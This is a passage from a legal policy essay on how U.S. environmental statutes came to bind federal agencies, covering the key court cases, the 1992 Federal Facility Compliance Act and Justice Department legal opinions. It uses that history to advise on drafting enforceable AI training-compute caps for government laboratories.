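The states had a stronger case on water than on air in *EPA v. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), usually called *EPA v. California*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Hancock*. Congress had not required states to use permits for air pollution, but it had built the 1972 water law around them. Every polluter that discharged into navigable waters needed a permit, which turned the law's general limits into obligations for that polluter. EPA issued the permits until a state had an approved programme. In May 1973 EPA approved California's programme but kept control of permits for federal sites, and it told Washington State that EPA could not delegate those permits to any state.

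Congress copied the federal-facility clause in the water law almost word for word from section 118, but added that agencies must comply "including the payment of reasonable service charges". The appeals court reasoned that Congress would not have ordered agencies to pay fees for permits they did not need, so it must have meant them to get state permits.

The Supreme Court disagreed, because "service charges" could just as well refer to charges for treating sewage. EPA explained that the air law lacked the phrase because sewers don't carry away air pollution. The states also cited a senator from the responsible committee, who remembered the words as meaning permit fees. He had said so nearly two years after the law passed, with the case already in court, and the justices gave it no weight. Percival thinks Congress probably did have the permit programme in mind, since states would want to recover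 the cost of running it. He may well be right, but the states needed a phrase with no other reasonable meaning.

The states lost less here than Kentucky did, because federal sites still needed a permit from EPA, and EPA had to write a state's stricter limits into it. The Court thought states might feel that EPA was going easy on federal polluters, and that Congress might have feared that states would shift the burden onto those polluters.

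A footnote in the opinion matters more to someone drafting a licensing law. The duty to hold an EPA permit came from the permit section alone, not the federal-facility clause. Agencies were not "persons" under the section that made discharging without a permit unlawful, so an agency without a permit was out of compliance, but its discharge was not "unlawful". EPA could issue orders and sue over such discharges only against "persons". If a compute statute repeated that structure, the Energy Department would need a federal licence for a large training run, but the licensing body could do little if the department trained without one.

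### What Congress added

Congress responded within four months. A House committee working on RCRA had proposed leaving enforcement against federal sites entirely to EPA, but Congress instead gave the states more authority over those sites than section 118 had. In 1977 it also rewrote the air and water clauses. The U.S. Code's *Application of Federal, State, and local law to Federal facilities* contains section 6001 of RCRA with later additions, and Percival quotes the air and water clauses. The table matches the new wording to the gaps it filled.

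| Words added | Where | Gap in the earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| "be subject to", before "comply with" | RCRA 1976; air and water 1977 | An agency could meet a state's standards without answering to the state |
| "all", before the list of requirements | RCRA 1976; air and water 1977 | The Court had pointed out that the word was missing |
| "both substantive and procedural" | RCRA 1976; similar words in 1977 | Agencies had to obey only substantive rules |
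| "any requirement for permits or reporting" | RCRA 1976; similar words in 1977 | No clause had named permits |
| "the exercise of any Federal, State, or local administrative authority" | Air and water 1977 | The Court had found no grant of administrative control to the states |
| "Federal, State, or local courts or in any other manner" | Air and water 1977 | The Court had treated the citizen suit in federal court as the states' only remedy |
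| "any nongovernmental entity", in place of "any person" | Water 1977 | The Act's "persons" included states and cities, so the comparison was loose |
| "management", beside "disposal" | RCRA 1978 and 1992 | Agencies could argue that handling waste was not disposing of it |

The House committee that wrote the new air clause wanted to settle these matters "once and for all". The clause did settle the question of permits, and in 1978 President Carter also ordered agencies to follow the same procedural rules as a private person, reversing Nixon's position. But the new clauses referred to "sanctions" without making clear whether that included fines for past violations, and agencies spent the next fifteen years litigating the question.

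Smaller gaps remained. In the 1980s an agency argued that RCRA's reference to waste "disposal" did not cover waste collection, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument. In 1985 a federal district court in Florida held that RCRA did not bind the government to a state law making polluters liable for releases regardless of fault. Federal agencies also challenged state regulatory fees as unlawful taxes on federal property.

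Several of these lessons apply directly to AI compute. A clause that covers requirements "respecting AI training" may not cover a limit on how fast a cluster can run, because the cluster might never be used for training. A general duty to train "safely" could fall outside the waiver, as Florida's liability rule did, while a numerical limit on FLOP is the kind of standard that federal facilities had to meet under *Hancock*. If the regulator charges for licences, the clause should name the fee.

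### Who should pay for silence

Percival calls the Court's 1976 readings "extraordinarily narrow". By his account, the litigation kept states from effectively regulating federal sites until 1977, seven years after section 118. He also found that because Congress updates its statutes one at a time, with more precise wording each time, a court can treat the precision of the newest one as a reason to read the older ones narrowly. In the 1992 case over Ohio's fines, the Court noted that a 1988 law on medical waste expressly counted the United States as a "person", while the statutes at issue did not.

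The Court had better grounds than this criticism allows, at least on the evidence from 1970 and 1972. The congressional reports on the air law referred to emission standards, and California conceded that the reports on the water law did not mention state permits. The appeals court in Kentucky's case found it undisputed that the federal sites were cooperating. The House committee explained what its predecessors had meant by section 118 only in 1977, seven years after the law passed and after the Court had rejected that reading.

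The disagreement is over who should have to go back to Congress when a statute is silent about permits. Percival would put that burden on the agencies, because they gained from every year of delay. The Court put it on the states, reasoning that a state official who can withhold a permit can shut down an Army base. Percival's answer suits a training cap better, but the Court's answer is the law. Percival's point about piecemeal repair also suggests how to draft the duty. Congress should write it once for all its compute statutes and refer to it in later ones, so that no court can compare a long version with a short one.

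### Which compute duties would survive

If a cap used the 1970 formula and required agencies to comply with "requirements respecting control of AI training" to the same extent as any person, the limit itself would bind them. The Energy Department could not lawfully exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run, for example, and a dated schedule for lowering the limit would count as a compliance schedule. The duties that make a limit work would be much less likely to bind agencies.

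- **Licence before training:** An agency could ignore a state licence, as the Army ignored Kentucky's permits. It would need a federal licence only if the licensing section itself covered agencies, as the permit section of the water law did.
- **Registration of clusters:** Putting a machine on a register does not reduce anybody's training, so it falls on the procedural side and an agency could decline.
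- **Reporting of runs:** An agency could send figures as a courtesy, as the TVA did, but a weapons laboratory has far more reason to refuse than a power station has. Congress knew how to close this gap before *Hancock*. In the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 it expressly required agencies to follow record-keeping and reporting rules for wells that inject fluids underground.
- **Audit:** The Court classed the gathering and checking of data with administrative methods, so an agency could turn auditors away unless another section let them in. The 1970 air law let states take over some of EPA's inspection powers, but not at new federal plants.
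- **Orders to pause:** An order to stop a run that has passed the limit has a fair chance, because the 1970 citizen suit section covered violations of official orders about an emission standard. An order to pause while the regulator checks the count is administrative control, and an agency could carry on training.

The answers are less certain for a federal regulator than for a state. *Hancock* rested partly on the special deference that a federal body gets when a state tries to regulate it, so a judge might read "requirements" more generously if the Commerce Department were the regulator. A drafter can avoid the question by listing all five duties in the clause, after the word "all".

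The split between substance and procedure would also harm a compute cap more than it harmed air pollution law. Outsiders can sample the air or the river downstream of a federal plant and compare the result with the standard. They can get the number of operations in a training run only from the facility's records or by estimating it from the cluster's size and running time. Kentucky overstated its case when it called a standard without a permit meaningless, because it already had the TVA's emission figures. The same complaint about a cap on El Capitan, which sits in a secure facility, would be close to true.

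Agencies would object most strongly to the licence, for the reason that persuaded Justice White. A regulator that can refuse a licence for El Capitan can stop the simulations that support the nuclear arsenal. The objection is much weaker if the licence applies to a single training run rather than the machine. Kentucky's permits applied to the plants that kept whole bases working, so a refusal would have closed the bases. If a regulator refused a licence for one run, the laboratory could go on simulating weapons on the same chips.

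The words "to the same extent as any person" also need care, because they give an agency the same duties as a private developer, with the same gaps. Adding them to the Secure AI Act, for example, would still not cover a government laboratory that never released its models, since a company that kept its models unreleased would owe nothing either. Equal treatment is worth having only if the limit applies to training itself.

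## Writing the penalties

A waiver of sovereign immunity must mention fines explicitly to cover them, and Congress learned how exact the wording must be from a lawsuit over Fernald, an Ohio plant where the Energy Department processed uranium.

### The Fernald case

Ohio sued the federal government in 1986 under state and federal water pollution and hazardous waste laws. The government admitted much of what the state alleged, including that Fernald had contaminated the soil, air and surface water with radioactive material, exceeded some of the limits in its water permit, and had no hazardous waste permit when the suit began. According to Percival, the plant released more than 300,000 pounds of uranium particles into the air over thirty-five years.

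The two sides settled almost everything by consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. They also agreed that the department would owe $250,000 if the law allowed fines for its past violations. The only question left in *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, which the Environmental Law Reporter prints in full, was therefore what the statutes meant.

The department conceded that it needed permits like any other polluter, and that a court could impose a coercive fine, meant to make a party obey an existing order. If a judge ordered Fernald to stop a discharge and the plant continued, the judge could fine the department for each day until it stopped. The department denied only that it could owe a punitive fine, which punishes a violation already committed. On its reading, a state had to find a violation, win a court order and then catch the department breaking the order before the department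 could be fined.

Ohio made two arguments for punitive fines under each of two statutes, RCRA and the Clean Water Act. The first was that the federal-facility clause let it impose its own fines and keep the money. The second was that the citizen suit section let it ask a federal judge for the larger fines in the federal statutes, which would go to the United States Treasury. A district court accepted all four arguments, but the Supreme Court rejected them on 21 April 1992.

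### Why "all requirements" left out fines

After *Hancock v. Train*, Congress had made agencies subject to "all" requirements under RCRA, "both substantive and procedural", and Ohio argued that those words must include fines. No justice agreed. Justice Souter, writing for the Court, looked at the examples Congress had put in parentheses after "requirements": permits, reporting, injunctions, and the sanctions a court uses to enforce an injunction. Permits and reports let a regulator check whether a site complies, and injunctions make it comply in future. None of the examples punishes past violations, and Souter took this as powerful evidence that Congress had not meant to allow such punishment.

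The Justice Department had also compared the two statutes in its *Memorandum for the Department of Energy*, filed in May 1991, observing that Ohio relied on the word "sanctions" to cover fines under the water law but on "requirements" to cover them under the waste law. If "requirements" already included fines, the water law would not have needed to mention sanctions separately.

A compute clause could have the same flaw. A drafter might list licences, registration, reporting, audits and pauses after the word "all" so that no agency can deny that it must comply with them. An agency that exceeds the cap could then argue that it owes no fines because the list does not mention them.

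The Clean Water Act gave Ohio a stronger argument. It subjected agencies to "process and sanctions", and it made the government liable for only two kinds of civil penalty: those "arising under Federal law", and those that state and local courts use to make a party obey their orders. This limit on which civil penalties the government owes seems to assume that it owes some. Souter answered that "sanction" can mean a coercive measure, and that Congress had paired the word with "process", the means by which courts enforce their orders. Ohio's fines did not "arise under" federal law, even though EPA had approved the state's programme, because the Court had long read the same phrase in the statute on federal court jurisdiction to exclude claims based on state law.

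That left the words about penalties arising under federal law with almost no effect. Souter admitted he could not explain them, and suggested, among other things, "Perhaps someone was careless." At oral argument, the government's lawyer had said that a conference committee added the sentence without explanation.

Justice White, joined by Justices Blackmun and Stevens, thought it absurd to disregard an explicit waiver in the water law because it was untidily drafted. He also thought state water programmes were federal in substance, because federal rules set their minimum fines and EPA could object to individual permits and enforce them itself. He read "arising under Federal law" as protecting agencies only from state laws that EPA had not reviewed. White had written the 1976 opinion in *Hancock*, which read a waiver strictly and ruled against Kentucky, but he thought the majority's reading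 here went too far.

### The word "person" in the citizen suit sections

Ohio argued from the citizen suit sections that the penalty sections cover the United States. Both statutes let a plaintiff sue "any person", and both say in parentheses that this includes the United States. Both also let the judge in such a suit apply "any appropriate civil penalties" under the statute's penalty section, which covers any "person" who breaks the law.

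The Court rejected the last step of the argument. In 1992, each statute's general definition of "person" listed states, cities and interstate bodies but not the United States. The penalty sections used that definition, and Souter reasoned that it still applied when citizen suits relied on those sections. He also noted that Congress had written "for the purpose of this section" elsewhere in the statutes when it wanted a special definition to apply throughout a section, but had not done so in the citizen suit sections. The United States therefore counted as a "person" when a plaintiff sued, but not when a judge imposed penalties.

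The three dissenters replied that the water law's general definitions apply "except as otherwise specifically provided", and that the citizen suit section specifically provided otherwise. White wrote that it was "impossible to fathom a clearer statement". His reading is the more natural one, and a justice told Ohio's lawyer at argument that the state's case looked much stronger on this section than on the federal-facility clause. But Ohio needed its reading to be the only possible one, and Souter's was at least possible.

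A compute bill that relied on the word "person" for both suits and fines would run the same risk, so it should name federal agencies in the penalty section itself.

### What Congress wrote in 1992

Congress was already trying to allow fines before the ruling. The House passed a bill in 1989 by 380 votes to 39, but it died in the Senate. By the oral argument in December 1991, both chambers had passed versions of a new bill. A justice remarked that its wording was clear, and the government's lawyer agreed. Percival thinks the ruling prompted Congress to pass the bill, though it also gave the administration more leverage in the final negotiations, which produced a three-year delay for some radioactive waste.

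Congress answered the Court almost phrase by phrase in the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. The Act's list of requirements that bind agencies includes administrative orders and every kind of civil or administrative fine. The words "include, but are not limited to" introduce the list, so a court cannot treat these examples as complete.

The next words cover fines "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature". The Court had used the labels punitive and coercive, and the department had won on the distinction between them. Congress made that distinction irrelevant.

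Fines also apply to "isolated, intermittent, or continuing violations". An agency can be fined for a single spill that was cleaned up long ago, even though a 1987 ruling had kept private plaintiffs from suing over wholly past violations. These words matter more for compute than any others in the Act. A leaking drum is a continuing violation, but a training run above a cap may happen only once and end within two weeks. A penalty that covered only continuing violations would miss most violations of the cap.

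Congress then added that the United States "hereby expressly waives any immunity otherwise applicable" to those requirements. Finally, it amended RCRA's general definition of "person" to include every department, agency and instrumentality of the United States. Citizen suits could now seek penalties from federal agencies, because the penalty section uses the general definition.

The Act also spells out the fees that agencies must pay, including charges for reviewing plans and inspecting sites. Justice Department officials had warned that states would use penalties to raise revenue, so Congress required states to spend the fines on environmental projects or enforcement, unless the state's constitution or an existing state law directed otherwise. If Congress gave states a role in a compute cap, a similar limit would be a simple way to address the same concern.

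The conference committee's report, reproduced in EPA's *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference*, described the result as the "full range of available enforcement tools". It also stated that the new waiver was not retroactive, so Ohio still could not collect its $250,000 even though Congress had adopted its position.

### Individuals and prison

The 1992 Act protects federal employees from civil penalties for anything they do within the scope of their official duties, but an employee who commits a crime under a federal or state waste law can still face a fine or prison. No agency can be a criminal defendant.

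The leading precedent, *United States v. Dee* (1990), is older than the Act. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three civilian engineers who had worked on chemical weapons for the Army in Maryland and had knowingly broken the rules on storing and disposing of hazardous waste. The court rejected their claim of sovereign immunity because federal officers have no general immunity from criminal prosecution. The engineers received probation and community service.

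State prosecutors had been less successful. In 1984 another appeals court held that RCRA did not let California prosecute the head of a veterans' hospital over medical waste. The 1992 wording, "any Federal or State" waste law, removes that obstacle, but Percival points out that another remains because many federal sites are enclaves, where the federal government claims exclusive criminal jurisdiction.

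Individual criminal liability suits a compute cap in one respect, because a laboratory cannot start a very large run without somebody approving it, and prosecutors could use that person's signature as evidence. The offence should cover anyone who knowingly authorises a run above the cap or files a false count. A junior engineer who submits the job should not bear the risk for the official who ordered it, and the protection from personal civil fines is worth copying for the same reason. Without that protection, careful staff would refuse to sign anything near the limit.

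Prosecution still depends on federal prosecutors, who may not want to charge fellow federal employees. Members of the Rocky Flats grand jury complained that they had wanted to indict employees of both the Energy Department and Rockwell, but that the U.S. Attorney had overruled them.

### The statutes Congress did not repair

The 1992 Act amended only the waste law, RCRA. The bill before the conference committee dealt only with RCRA, and other committees were responsible for the Clean Water Act. Percival expected Congress to make the same change to the water law when it next renewed it, perhaps in the following session. OSTI, the Energy Department's library of research documents, lists a Senate bill from April 1998 called the Federal Facilities Clean Water Compliance Act. Congress did not enact it. A state still cannot fine a federal plant for past water violations.

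The Clean Air Act is worse in this respect, because whether a state can impose punitive fines on a federal plant depends on where the plant is. The act's federal-facility clause repeats the water law's phrase "process and sanctions" but omits its sentence limiting civil penalties. The House committee that wrote the clause in 1977 expected agencies to face "civil or criminal penalties", and before 1992 district courts in Alabama and Tennessee had let states seek them. The Sixth Circuit then allowed punitive state fines in *United States v. Tennessee Air Pollution Control Board* (1999). The Ninth Circuit rejected them in a Sacramento case in 2000, as did the Eleventh Circuit in *City of Jacksonville v. Department of the Navy* (2003).

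Much of the disagreement concerned another section of the Act, which preserves a state's power to obtain "any judicial remedy or sanction" against a federal agency. The Sixth Circuit read the statute as a clear enough waiver, but the Eleventh Circuit thought "sanction" was as ambiguous there as the Supreme Court had found it in the Clean Water Act.

If a compute statute borrowed the Clean Air Act's wording and gave states a role, whether the federal government could be fined would depend on the circuit. Tennessee, in the Sixth Circuit, could argue for a fine over a run on Lux at Oak Ridge, while California, in the Ninth, would probably fail to get one over an identical run on El Capitan.

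### The test the Supreme Court uses now

The Court restated its test in *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024). Reginald Kirtz had borrowed money from a part of the Agriculture Department. He said he had repaid the loan but the agency kept telling a credit bureau he was behind, which damaged his credit score. When he sued for damages, the agency claimed immunity.

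Under *Kirtz*, a court will find a waiver if Congress either expressly removes the government's immunity or creates a right to sue and expressly allows such suits against the government. The credit reporting law did the second, because it let consumers sue any "person" who broke it and defined "person" to include government agencies. The agency argued that the law also needed a separate provision addressing immunity, but the Court disagreed.

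*Kirtz* is more favorable to plaintiffs in tone than the 1992 opinion, but it did not overrule that decision, which settled the meaning of the Clean Water Act's citizen suit section. One could argue that the section would otherwise meet the *Kirtz* standard, because it names the United States as a defendant and mentions civil penalties.

The drafter of a compute statute should satisfy both halves of the test, as the 1992 Act does for waste, since adding the second sentence has no drawback. The plaintiff in *Kirtz* sought compensation, whereas a fine is punishment, so the case may not extend to fines. At the argument in the Ohio case, the government's lawyer cited *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Ault*, which arose from federal control of the railways during the First World War. Congress had made the federal railways subject to "all laws and liabilities" of common carriers, and the Court held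 that this covered compensation but not penalties.

### Does a fine move an agency?

Ohio's lawyer, Jack Van Kley, told the Court that the public stigma of a penalty was the most effective deterrent for a federal agency. Justice Scalia replied that the administrators he knew were not "terribly embarrassable people", and that a court order declaring the agency a lawbreaker would embarrass it just as much as a penalty would. He could not see what moving money between two federal accounts would add.

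Van Kley answered that an agency fights hard for its appropriation, dislikes losing any of it, and may have to explain the loss to Congress when it asks for more. He added from experience that federal agencies had offered to pay Ohio if the state did not call the payment a civil penalty. That is decent evidence that agencies dislike the label itself, although it comes from an advocate.

Souter doubted that an agency would defy an injunction, and noted that coercive fines, once they start running, can be "every dollar as onerous" as punitive ones. White countered that under the existing rules, federal facilities broke the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry, and the Defense and Energy Departments complied with RCRA at rates 10 to 15 percent lower than private firms did. This record shows that the threat of an injunction had not been enough to ensure compliance, though it does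 not isolate the effect of fines, because weapons plants handle unusually difficult waste.

The penalties were small. According to Percival, the House committee's report on the 1992 Act found 27 cases in which states had sought RCRA penalties from federal sites. The amounts ranged from $61 to $125,000 and averaged $4,750. If that average covers all 27 cases, the total was about $128,000, and subtracting the largest leaves about $125 for each of the other 26. Either most of the fines were trivial or the committee left the largest out of its average. The Congressional Budget Office reported an Energy Department estimate that the department had paid about $1 million in environmental fines to states and EPA since 1979, less than $100,000 a year. Percival puts the department's budget at about $20 billion.

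EPA's own penalties were larger. GAO's *Federal Facilities* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 61 cases between November 1989 and October 1996 in which EPA assessed a total of $16.4 million against federal agencies. The parties had settled 41 of them for $2.4 million in cash, or about $58,000 a case, and about $6 million in environmental projects that the agencies agreed to carry out.

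| Site | What went wrong | EPA's penalty | Cash paid | Projects | Months of negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia Ordnance Works (Army) | Missed a deadline for cleanup studies | $2.0 million | $500,000 | None | 7 |
| Rocky Flats (Energy Department) | Missed deadlines for cleanup studies | $3.7 million | $700,000 | $2.1 million | 4 |
| El Centro (Navy) | Improper storage and other waste violations | $258,000 | $100,000 | $283,000 | 20 |

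EPA officials told GAO that the penalties worked because agencies dislike the publicity and may have to seek special funding to pay. The officials have an interest in believing this, and GAO did not test the claim. More than half of the 61 cases, including the two largest in the table, concerned cleanup agreements that the agencies had signed, with penalties of up to $10,000 a week for missed deadlines. An agency that has agreed to penalties in advance has less to litigate. A laboratory could agree to them in the same way when it files notice of a large run.

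### Whose budget pays

Scalia's objection is strongest if the fine does not come out of the agency's own appropriation. The Judgment Fund is a standing appropriation from which the Treasury pays court judgments and settlements against the government when no other source exists. The 1992 Act does not specify who pays a fine. According to the House committee's report, an agency that admitted liability, or agreed to pay after an administrative hearing, would pay from its own appropriation. If it disputed the fine and sent the case to the Attorney General, the Judgment Fund would pay.

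President Bush (1992), in his *Statement on Signing Legislation Waiving Federal Immunity*, objected that letting agencies avoid paying fines they had fought and lost "would put incentives in the wrong place". He was right, because an agency that admitted its mistake would still have to pay. He wrote that penalties would lose their coercive effect and the waiver would become a "revenue sharing program" for the states. He announced that fines would come from agency appropriations "unless otherwise required by law".

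Percival, by contrast, worried that fines might become harder to collect if each one had to come out of an agency's budget. A presidential statement also cannot bind a later administration as a statute can. Congress has since used a solution that meets both concerns. Under the No FEAR Act of 2002, the Judgment Fund pays employees who win discrimination cases against federal agencies, and the agency must then repay the fund. A compute statute could do the same and charge the repayment to the programme that ordered the run. The regulator would not have to wait for its money, and a weapons office could not shift the cost of its penalties to climate research.

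### Penalties for a run that is already over

RCRA let EPA seek up to $25,000 for each day of violation. If compute violations were fined by the day, an operator with a faster cluster would finish the same run sooner and pay less. A run that reached 10^26 FLOP in twelve days would draw a fine of at most $300,000, even if every day counted as a violation. NVIDIA's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the chips for that run would cost about $55 million. EPA's policy is to set penalties high enough to recover what the violator gained by breaking the law. The nearest equivalent for compute is a fine for each operation above the cap, set no lower than the market price of computing time.

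Even that may not deter a weapons programme that thinks the model is worth having. Congress could instead bar the use of appropriated funds for any training run above the cap. This needs no waiver, regulator or plaintiff. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who spend money that Congress has not made available face discipline, and they commit a crime if they do so knowingly and wilfully. But the agency itself normally has to discover and report the breach, and prosecutions are practically unknown. A ban in an annual spending bill also lapses with the bill unless Congress makes it permanent, and it would not necessarily stop a private customer who pays for time on Lux.

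Cutting the laboratory's budget afterwards is a cruder version of the same idea, and it would hurt researchers who had nothing to do with the run. Taking away computing time would better target the programme responsible. A programme that overran the cap by a million node-hours could lose that many from its next allocation.

An automatic stop would take effect before the harm. The statute would end the authority for a run when its computation reached the cap, and the laboratory's scheduling software, which already meters jobs, would halt it. Because the stop is part of the limit, an agency would have trouble dismissing it as a regulator's procedure. A mistaken halt would be tolerable because developers save copies of a model during training, so the run could resume from the last copy. The weakness is that the laboratory controls the software and the count. Staff could evade the cap by splitting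 one run into several jobs, so the counting rule must add together all the computation that goes into one model.

If every safeguard fails, the agency will still have a model trained above the cap. A statute can make it unlawful to keep or use that model, so that the violation continues after training ends. A judge could then order the laboratory to lock or delete the model and fine the agency for each day it delayed. In 1992 the Energy Department conceded that courts could already impose such fines on it under RCRA and the Clean Water Act.

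## Choosing who enforces against an agency

A judge can order a laboratory to delete a model only if somebody brings a case. A federal regulator, the states, private plaintiffs and Congress could each enforce a compute cap, and all four have acted against polluting federal agencies since the 1970s. The President can overrule a regulator but not a state. However, few states have a large government cluster within their borders. Private plaintiffs must show that a violation injured them, which is hard when the violation is a training run. Congress can withhold money, but it cannot order a run to stop without passing a law.

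### The Justice Department's objection

The Justice Department refuses to let one agency sue another, citing two articles of the Constitution. Article II gives the executive power to the President, so the department argues that he, not a judge, should settle disputes between his subordinates. Article III limits federal courts to actual cases between opposing parties, and the department considers two agencies under one President to be the same party.

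The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that settles legal disputes between executive agencies, set out the Article III argument in *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989). It accepted that the Supreme Court had heard cases with federal bodies on both sides, but it thought a private party had usually been the real opponent. In *United States v. ICC* (1949), for example, the government complained as a shipper that railroads had overcharged it, and sued to overturn an Interstate Commerce Commission decision in the railroads' favour. The United States was both plaintiff and defendant, but the Court heard the case because the railroads would have to pay if the government won.

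That exception could matter on Lux, the Oak Ridge cluster that sells computing time to outside customers. If the Commerce Department sued the Energy Department over a run that a private customer had directed, the customer would arguably be the real opponent. If a weapons laboratory trained a model for its own use, the dispute would involve only the two agencies.

*United States v. Nixon* (1974) is harder for OLC to explain. The Supreme Court let a special prosecutor, an executive officer, enforce a subpoena against the President. OLC reads the case as being about Nixon in his private capacity, but that is hard to reconcile with his claim of an official privilege over official conversations. The Court did stress the unusual setting, however, which a dispute over a training run would not share.

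### Four opinions on fines

One agency can fine another without going to court, and OLC has written four opinions on when it can do so. The 1989 opinion concerns the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the closest American parallel to an AI licensing body. The NRC licenses reactors and radioactive materials, including those held by government agencies. Congress defined "person" in the Atomic Energy Act to include every government agency except the Commission. The parallel is imperfect because the NRC does not license most Energy Department sites.

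In 1986 radioactive material spilled from a barrel at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to fine the Air Force $102,500 because it believed the base had not reported the spill adequately. The Air Force disputed that its staff had deliberately kept quiet. It took no part in the Commission's hearings and argued that the Constitution barred the fine unless the President approved it first.

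Writing for OLC, William Barr, who later became Attorney General, rejected that argument. He reasoned that the President must have the opportunity to review a dispute between his subordinates but need not use it. The Air Force could have taken the matter to the President at any time after the notice arrived. Barr agreed with the Air Force that the NRC could not sue for the money, but the Act made a suit unnecessary. The Commission can impose a fine, but only the Attorney General can collect it, and he may reduce or cancel it. If he thought the Air Force should pay, he could decide that within the executive branch.

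In 1980 the NRC asked Congress for the power to collect its own fines, partly because the Attorney General might settle for less, but Congress refused. An AI commission set up the same way could fine the Energy Department for hiding a computing run, but the Attorney General, who serves in the cabinet with the Energy Secretary, could reduce the fine to nothing.

The Fair Housing Act did not expressly authorise one federal agency to enforce it against another. The Department of Housing and Urban Development wanted to bring discrimination charges against the Agriculture Department, which admitted that the Act's ban on discrimination bound it but denied that another agency could prosecute it. The Act let the housing department charge any "person" or "entity". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of Department of Housing and Urban Development to Initiate Enforcement Actions* (1994) concluded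 that this wording was not enough, because enforcement between agencies raises serious constitutional questions and Congress must therefore authorise it expressly. The scheme was also awkward because the Attorney General could have had to represent both the person complaining and the department accused.

OLC also refused to keep the administrative hearings without the lawsuits, reasoning that Congress would then be dictating how the President settles disputes among his subordinates. A compute cap on "any entity" could fail in the same way, leaving the Energy Department under a duty that no federal regulator could enforce.

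The Defense Department also denied that EPA could fine it under the Clean Air Act. This time the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) sided with EPA, in *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997). In 1977 Congress had added federal agencies to the Act's definition of "person", and a House committee had explained that it did so to let EPA punish them. The Defense Department objected that the Act forbids any review of a fine's validity or amount once EPA sues to collect it. OLC replied that this rule binds only courts, so the President can still resolve the dispute by whatever process he chooses.

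The last dispute was about underground fuel tanks. After the Supreme Court rejected Ohio's fines in 1992, Congress added express language on fines to the hazardous waste section of RCRA but not to the section on tanks. The Defense Department argued that tank fines were therefore still barred. The Office of Legal Counsel's *EPA Assessment of Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (2000) rejected this argument because sovereign immunity protects the government from suits by outsiders and does not apply when one federal agency fines another. It relied instead on a different sentence, in which Congress let EPA bring enforcement actions against any federal agency as it would against anyone else.

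A federal regulator may fine another agency if Congress has clearly authorised it and the President can still decide the dispute. States and private plaintiffs need the waiver of immunity that Congress wrote in 1992 to obtain fines, but a federal regulator needs only the clear authorisation. A drafter should include both the waiver and the authorisation, in separate sentences, so that a flaw in one does not disable the other.

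OLC's opinions bind the executive branch by custom, and a later head of the office can revise them. Disputes over authority can also be slow to resolve. EPA asked OLC the question in October 1995, and OLC answered it in the 1997 opinion.

### Orders, and who settles the argument

In 1986 the Energy Department challenged EPA's power to give orders to other agencies, in a dispute over the weapons sites at Rocky Flats and Hanford. The Justice Department backed the challenge with the argument from Article II. Congress responded in 1992 with the FFCA, under which EPA "may commence an administrative enforcement action" against any agency, in the same way and in the same circumstances as against a private company. According to the conference report that EPA reproduces, the drafters meant this to limit EPA's discretion, so that if it files a formal complaint for a type of violation at a private plant,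 it must do the same at a federal one.

When Congress let EPA issue orders against federal agencies, it also gave the agencies a right to confer with EPA before an order becomes final. The delay does little harm when the order concerns a leaking drum, but a twelve-day training run could finish while officials were still arranging the meeting. A compute statute should keep the right to confer and require the laboratory to pause the run until the meeting is over.

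If conferring fails, an executive order usually determines who hears the dispute. President Carter issued the two main ones. Executive Order 12088 of 1978 tells EPA to make every effort to resolve pollution disputes with other agencies and to refer those it can't resolve to the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Carter stated that this procedure supplemented ordinary sanctions and did not replace them. Executive Order 12146 of 1979 requires agencies whose heads serve at the President's pleasure to submit their legal disputes to the Attorney General, who in practice relies on the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). In February 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which makes his and the Attorney General's readings of the law binding on executive employees, including those at independent commissions.

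Legal disputes over a compute cap would often be about what counts towards it. For example, the regulator might think that computation used to generate synthetic data counts towards a model's total, and the Energy Department might disagree. OLC would settle the question, probably without a court reviewing it, and its answer would bind the regulator. This is the strongest reason to put the counting rule in the statute rather than in regulations.

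### The Tennessee Valley Authority's coal plants

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has gone furthest in resisting these arrangements. In November 1999 EPA ordered it to get permits for fourteen past projects at nine coal-fired plants, because EPA said the work had raised their pollution. TVA called the work routine maintenance, which the law exempts. EPA agreed to reconsider, and after a six-day hearing its appeals board upheld part of the order in September 2000. By then EPA had abandoned or failed to prove about half of its allegations.

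The Associate Attorney General wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) that it had no permission to sue EPA, but TVA sued anyway. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit let the case proceed. TVA had used its own lawyers since 1933, and in 1983 Congress had barred the Attorney General from spending money to represent TVA unless TVA asked. The court also rejected the argument that two agencies under one President had no real case between them, though it found several of the questions "complex and close".

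TVA's victory on that point got it into court, but in June 2003 the Eleventh Circuit (2003) dismissed its case because EPA's order was not "final" agency action. The court found part of the Clean Air Act unconstitutional. As Trimble summarises the ruling in *Environmental Law*, the Act violated due process by letting EPA issue an order that carried civil and criminal penalties for disobedience without giving the recipient a chance to contest the alleged violation in court. The order therefore had no legal force, and the court could not review it.

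The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) no longer had to obey EPA's order. EPA could have sued a private company in a trial court and proved the violations. But *United States Environmental Protection Agency v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, the Solicitor General's petition asking the Supreme Court to take the case, explained that EPA could not sue TVA because the government regards suits between agencies as outside the courts' power. The Supreme Court declined the case in 2004. The dispute ended in 2011, when TVA settled with EPA, four states and three environmental groups and agreed to close 18 of its coal-fired units.

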